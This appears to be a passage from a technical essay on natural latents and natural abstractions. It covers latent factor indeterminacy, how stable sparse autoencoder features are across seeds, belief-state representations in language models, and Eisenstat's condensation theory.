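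|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.272 | 26 | 1.9 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.122 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 2.1 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.98 | 0.021 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 0.31 | 0.023 | 0.0064 | 1.00 | 0.0027 |

For two-valued variables like these, Olson's proof already allows C = 2, but the guarantee is still useless if the labellers are wrong 10% of the time. With C = 96, it would be useful only if they were wrong less than once in a thousand labels.

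The coin's bias is a harder case because its stochastic errors for two batches of flips total about 1 bit, however many flips there are. With C = 7, the guarantee becomes useful only when the batches share more than 7 bits of information, which takes about 75,000 flips per batch. With C = 96, it would take about 10⁵⁸ flips per batch.

Someone who has a candidate function can calculate its errors directly, without the constant. The constant matters more when a search finds no accurate function. If the best deterministic latent for two observations has a total error of 0.7 bits, then with C = 7 every stochastic latent has an error of at least 0.1 bits, so anyone who needs an error below 0.1 bits can stop searching that pair.

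### When the data don't determine the factor

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for almost a century. Charles Spearman explained the correlations between test scores with a hidden factor, general intelligence or g. In a review of Spearman's 1927 book, Edwin Wilson pointed out that many different variables could serve as g. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) shows that this problem remains even when we know the number of factors and every parameter of the model.

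We can see why by splitting the factor F into P + N, where P is the best prediction of F from the test scores and N is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with the scores. The variable F* = P − N has the same variance as F and the same correlation with every test. If all the variables are normally distributed, F* also has the same joint distribution with the tests as F does, so the model gives no basis for choosing F over F*.

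If F has a variance of 1 and the tests predict it with squared correlation ρ², then P has variance ρ² and N has variance 1 − ρ². The correlation between F and F* is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

A measure of indeterminacy associated with Louis Guttman is the lowest correlation possible between two valid versions of the factor. It is zero when ρ² is 0.5, so two researchers could agree on every parameter and every prediction and still have uncorrelated factors.

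More tests reduce the problem. In the table, each test has a correlation of 0.5 with the factor.

| Number of tests | Squared correlation, ρ² | Lowest correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 297 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Peeters proves that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of observed variables goes to infinity, and concludes that the factor model suits very high-dimensional data better than it suits traditional behavioural surveys. This is encouraging for studying a network with thousands of neurons, but only if many of them carry independent evidence about the same factor.

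The example also shows how much the independence assumption matters. If two people draw their versions of the factor from its distribution given the scores, with independent noise, the correlation between the versions is ρ². It falls to 2ρ² − 1 only if their noise is exactly opposite.

Some statisticians regard this as ordinary uncertainty. Peeters attributes to David Bartholomew the view that the factor has a spread-out posterior distribution, which we should report. Michael Maraun, however, argued in 1996 that every variable satisfying the model's equations qualifies equally as the factor. The two sides agree on P, which is a function of the scores, but P isn't a valid factor because holding it fixed doesn't make the scores independent. With three equally good tests, P is proportional to the sum of the scores, and among people with the same sum, any two of the scores have a correlation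 of −0.5.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee a small error in bits either. If we split about 300 such tests into two halves, the halves share 2.3 bits of information, and the factor's stochastic errors total about 1 bit. With C = 7, the guarantee from Lorell's theorem is again weaker than what a constant summary achieves.

In variational autoencoders, which learn latent variables by training a network, the distribution of a latent given the data sometimes becomes the same as its overall distribution. Peeters treats this collapse as the same indeterminacy. The collapse corresponds to ρ² = 0 in the factor model, where two valid versions of the factor can be exact opposites.

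### Features that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders give a direct test of whether two extractions agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared between seeds. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but isn't a complete list of what the model uses.

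*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more agreement among 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly all the runs or almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because these autoencoders had an eighth as many features as the one with 30% agreement and were trained on a different model.

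The matching rule was also fairly lenient. Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. At 0.7, each direction accounts for only about half the variance along the other.

Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic explanations more often linked unstable features to fragments of words and stable ones to phrases or broader meanings. But plausible explanations are weak evidence, because earlier work also found them for autoencoders trained on networks with random weights.

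Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Similarly, if the grid on one city map is rotated relative to the grid on another, both coordinates on one map determine both coordinates on the other, but no single coordinate determines another. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports even less agreement for networks that solve physics equations, with an average cosine of only about 0.35 between matched features of different autoencoders.

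These results don't contradict the uniqueness theorem for natural latents, because an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, which doesn't require mediation or redundancy. The results show that two functions of the same activations can both be useful without being the same concept. Stable features are better candidates for natural latents, but someone would still have to measure their mediation and redundancy errors.

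### Beliefs that are functions of the input

Language models can represent a hidden variable even when their input doesn't determine its value. Suppose a process with hidden states produces a sequence of tokens. The tokens so far usually leave the current state uncertain, but they determine the probability of each state. This list of probabilities, called the belief state, is a deterministic summary of the past. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes it as the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future.

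In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 such processes. They fitted a linear probe to 1,000 late positions in each sequence and tested it on 4,000 others. For each combination of model and process, the probe at the best layer explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the belief state. Probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs explained very little.

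They also changed the activations in the directions the probe had found. The model's predictions stayed about as good as before when the new value corresponded to the correct belief, but became much worse when it corresponded to an unrelated one. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone that the models use the belief state. But they didn't make full use of it, since Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only about as well as a rule based on the last four or so tokens. Probes also transferred between related processes better than expected from the belief states, so some of what the probes detected was not specific to one process.

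Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) studied a simpler case in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, using transformers with only 4,051 parameters. A hidden fair bit has two noisy effects, and in one version each effect matches the bit with probability 0.9. The odds on the bit's value are then 9 to 1 after one effect, 81 to 1 after two that agree, and even after two that disagree. The networks approximately represented these odds, even in a context where the relevant combinations had been withheld from training.

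But the belief state is a poor natural latent. If the two effects are the observations, seeing one leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the final odds, because the other may agree or disagree with it. When the final odds are even, each effect determines the other, so the effects still share 0.18 bits of dependence on average once the odds are known. The deterministic errors total 1.54 bits, while a constant has an error of 0.32 bits. Training a network for prediction therefore favors computing belief states, but this is no evidence that the network also computes deterministic natural latents.

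### Objections to the programme

Research on natural latents is part of a wider programme on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds will tend to form the same concepts. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the programme. One aim is to find the parts of an AI system that represent its goals and replace them with what its users value.

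Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains its appeal using the example of a box of gas. After a long time, almost anyone predicting one particle's velocity can do no better than a distribution that depends on the average energy. Improving on it would require simulating every particle, so even a much more intelligent predictor would need the concept of energy. The hope is that such a predictor would also need concepts like "tree" and "window".

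Soares shared this hope but objected that Wentworth's early theorems didn't support it. One theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, and Soares constructed an example in which its conclusion did not carry over to finite approximations. There are only finitely many windows, so Soares doubted that the theorem explained anything about the concept of a window.

Another objection was that the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, which Wentworth had generalised, assumes that a small sufficient summary exists. Soares wanted to know why such summaries exist so often and how to find them. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap.

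The later results apply to as few as two observations and have explicit error bounds, which resolves the first objection. The second remains because Lorell's theorem gives a good deterministic latent only if a good stochastic one exists.

Wentworth and Lorell argue from empirical evidence that shared concepts are common. Children learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already narrowed down the likely meanings. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and researchers can often merge parts of different networks. This is good evidence that concepts converge, but it doesn't show that natural latents are the reason, because the networks also have similar training data and designs.

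Soares also expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow very many natural abstractions. The ones a mind used would then depend on its design, training and goals. The existing theorems don't rule this out, because each choice of X1 and X2 can give a different natural latent.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses part of this problem by allowing many concepts at once. *Condensation* describes the theory's goals as similar to those of the work on natural latents. Each concept has a scope, the set of observations it is about. It must be possible to reconstruct each observation exactly from the concepts whose scopes include it.

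In this theory, we score a set of concepts by how few bits we have to read to answer questions about the observations. To learn about some of the observations, we read every concept whose scope includes at least one of them. The number of bits we read can't be lower than the entropy of those observations. In a perfect condensation, it equals that entropy for every question.

*Elementary Condensation* gives an example with three words. A coin flip selects animals or tools as the topic, and each word is then one of two equally likely words on that topic. If we store the words separately, reading two of them takes 4 bits, although their joint entropy is 3 bits, because we read the topic twice. If we store the topic once, with all three words as its scope, and one further bit for each word, reading any set of the words takes the minimum number of bits.

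For the noisy bits, the excess bits needed to answer a question match the errors of deterministic latents. If we store X1 and X2 separately, answering a question about both takes 0.531 bits more than necessary, which is the error of a constant latent. If we store X1 as a shared concept and record separately whether X2 differs from it, answering a question about X2 alone takes 0.469 bits more than necessary, which is the error of X1. Noise in a concept always adds to the number of bits used, as it does in the deterministic information bottleneck.

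Condensation can also succeed where a single natural latent fails, as in the earlier example where each pair of three observations shares a coin flip that the third lacks. A condensation gives each flip a scope of only the pair that shares it, so every question can be answered with the minimum amount of information.

*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that in a perfect condensation, any observation in a concept's scope determines the concept. Any two perfect condensations also agree, in the sense that a concept in one, together with all of that condensation's concepts of wider scope, determines its counterpart in the other. The uniqueness of exact natural latents is a special case of this agreement. The paper also shows that an approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation with at most twice the error.

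When agreement is only approximate, two people's concepts may not match one to one. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat describes a random walk by its positions at the ends of nested intervals. If two people divide the walk at different points, their concepts differ, but a few of one person's concepts nearly determine each of the other's. Eisenstat still wants less artificial examples to which the agreement theorems apply, and a theory that can handle concepts of similar scale, such as a tree and its branches.

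The theory doesn't include a method for finding good concepts, but *Elementary Condensation* uses its score to compare existing methods. One experiment used the openings of 50,000 children's stories, with word positions as the observations. The candidate concepts came from the activations of GPT-2 small and a smaller transformer. Sparse autoencoders scored better than principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, and both scored better than random directions.

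The ranking of the methods reversed when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier. The autoencoder used separate features for individual words, while principal components made broader distinctions that conveyed more information with the same number of features. On random passages from the web, no method found much shared structure between word positions, though dividing the text by grammatical phrases might have revealed some shared concepts.

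These experiments compare scores, but they don't test whether two good condensations of a network's data agree. The post suggests testing this with two autoencoders trained from different seeds. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that groups of features may agree where single features don't.
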